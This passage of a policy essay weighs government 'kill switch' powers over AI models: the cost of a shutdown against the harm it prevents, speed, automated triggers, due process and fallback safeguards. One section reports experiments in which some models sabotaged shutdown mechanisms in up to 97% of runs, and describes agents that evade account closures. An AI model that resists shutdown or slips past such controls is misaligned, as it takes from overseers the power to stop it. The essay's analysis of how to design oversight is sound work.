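Shutting down a model that many organisations depend on can harm people who had nothing to do with the incident that prompted the shutdown. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and advises organisations to plan for one. A hospital that uses a model to sort emergency patients cannot wait nineteen days for it to return, as users of Fable 5 did.

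The cost of a shutdown also affects how sure officials need to be before they order it. If a stop would prevent the whole harm, it is worth ordering when:

*probability that the danger is real × harm prevented > cost of the stop*

Suppose an AI agent may be about to cause $1 billion of damage. Shutting the model down for everyone would cost its users $50 million, so officials should do it if they think the chance of damage is above 5%. Closing one customer's access would cost only $100,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.01%. An authority that can only shut the model down for everyone needs much stronger evidence before it acts, and the damage may happen while it waits. Critics of kill switches and people who want faster intervention therefore both have a reason to support narrower shutdown powers.

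The calculation is only as reliable as its figures, and nobody can estimate the harm from a new kind of incident well. It also assumes that the narrow cut would work, but closing one account may only delay an agent that can move to another.

### Speed

Legal orders are slow compared with software. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an order only after a defined incident had happened, so the department could limit the damage but not prevent the first harm. Officials would then have to find the right company and determine that its system was responsible, which took OpenAI four days with its own agents.

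A government power is therefore more useful against harm that continues for days than against harm that is over in minutes. To stop the faster kind, somebody has to authorise an automated interrupter in advance, as exchanges do. Exchanges can use share prices as a trigger, but no single figure shows that an agent has become dangerous. Bureau of AI suggests that companies write down observable warning signs, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and name the person who must respond. Some of these signs could trigger an automatic stop, though false alarms would be common at first.

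Some AI systems may also resist being stopped. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies are building ways to stop AI systems in an emergency, but researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. Perez reports that Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

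That experiment placed models in an artificial situation designed to elicit misbehaviour. In a test with more realistic scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. Perez found only two cases of resistance among his 1,213 incidents. One was a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it.

A model that resists being stopped can still act only through the program that carries out its requests. Whoever controls that program can close the agent's accounts or cut its connection, whatever the model writes. This is a good reason to place the off switch outside the agent, but it works only if the agent has not already gained access to other accounts or machines.

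### Due process

A company that loses its main product by government order should be able to contest the decision, but a full hearing beforehand would take longer than most emergencies last. The AI Kill Switch Act therefore puts the review after the order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. The department would have to decide within five days, and a federal appeals court could review the order within 60 days.

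This is similar to how aviation authorities ground an aircraft, and it puts safety first while the facts are uncertain. But the bill sets no limit on how long an order lasts and no conditions for lifting it, so the department could leave an order in place unless the company proved in court that the order was wrong.

Under the fuller set of rules Perez proposes, an emergency order would have to name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, state the conditions for resuming, and expire after a short time unless the authority showed again that the order was necessary. It could apply to cloud providers and other infrastructure operators as well as developers. Every company needed to carry out a shutdown would agree on a plan before the system went into use. These proposals would fix several faults of the June directive, but they depend on companies in different countries accepting the same plan,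 and Perez does not show how one government could make them do so.

He also wants protection for cases in which the stop fails:

- Equipment that an agent controls, such as an oven, would have a manual switch that anyone present could use.
- Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to be able to provide a minimum service without the AI system.
- Institutions would keep copies of essential records where the agent could not reach them.
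- Some actions would take effect only after a delay, so that a person could still cancel them.

The delay is the easiest of these to try, since the travel insurer could hold every payment above $2,000 for a day without asking anyone's permission. Most customers would hardly notice, and a claims handler who found a fault in the morning could still cancel the previous afternoon's large payments. The delay would give her more time to act, so she would not need a faster switch.
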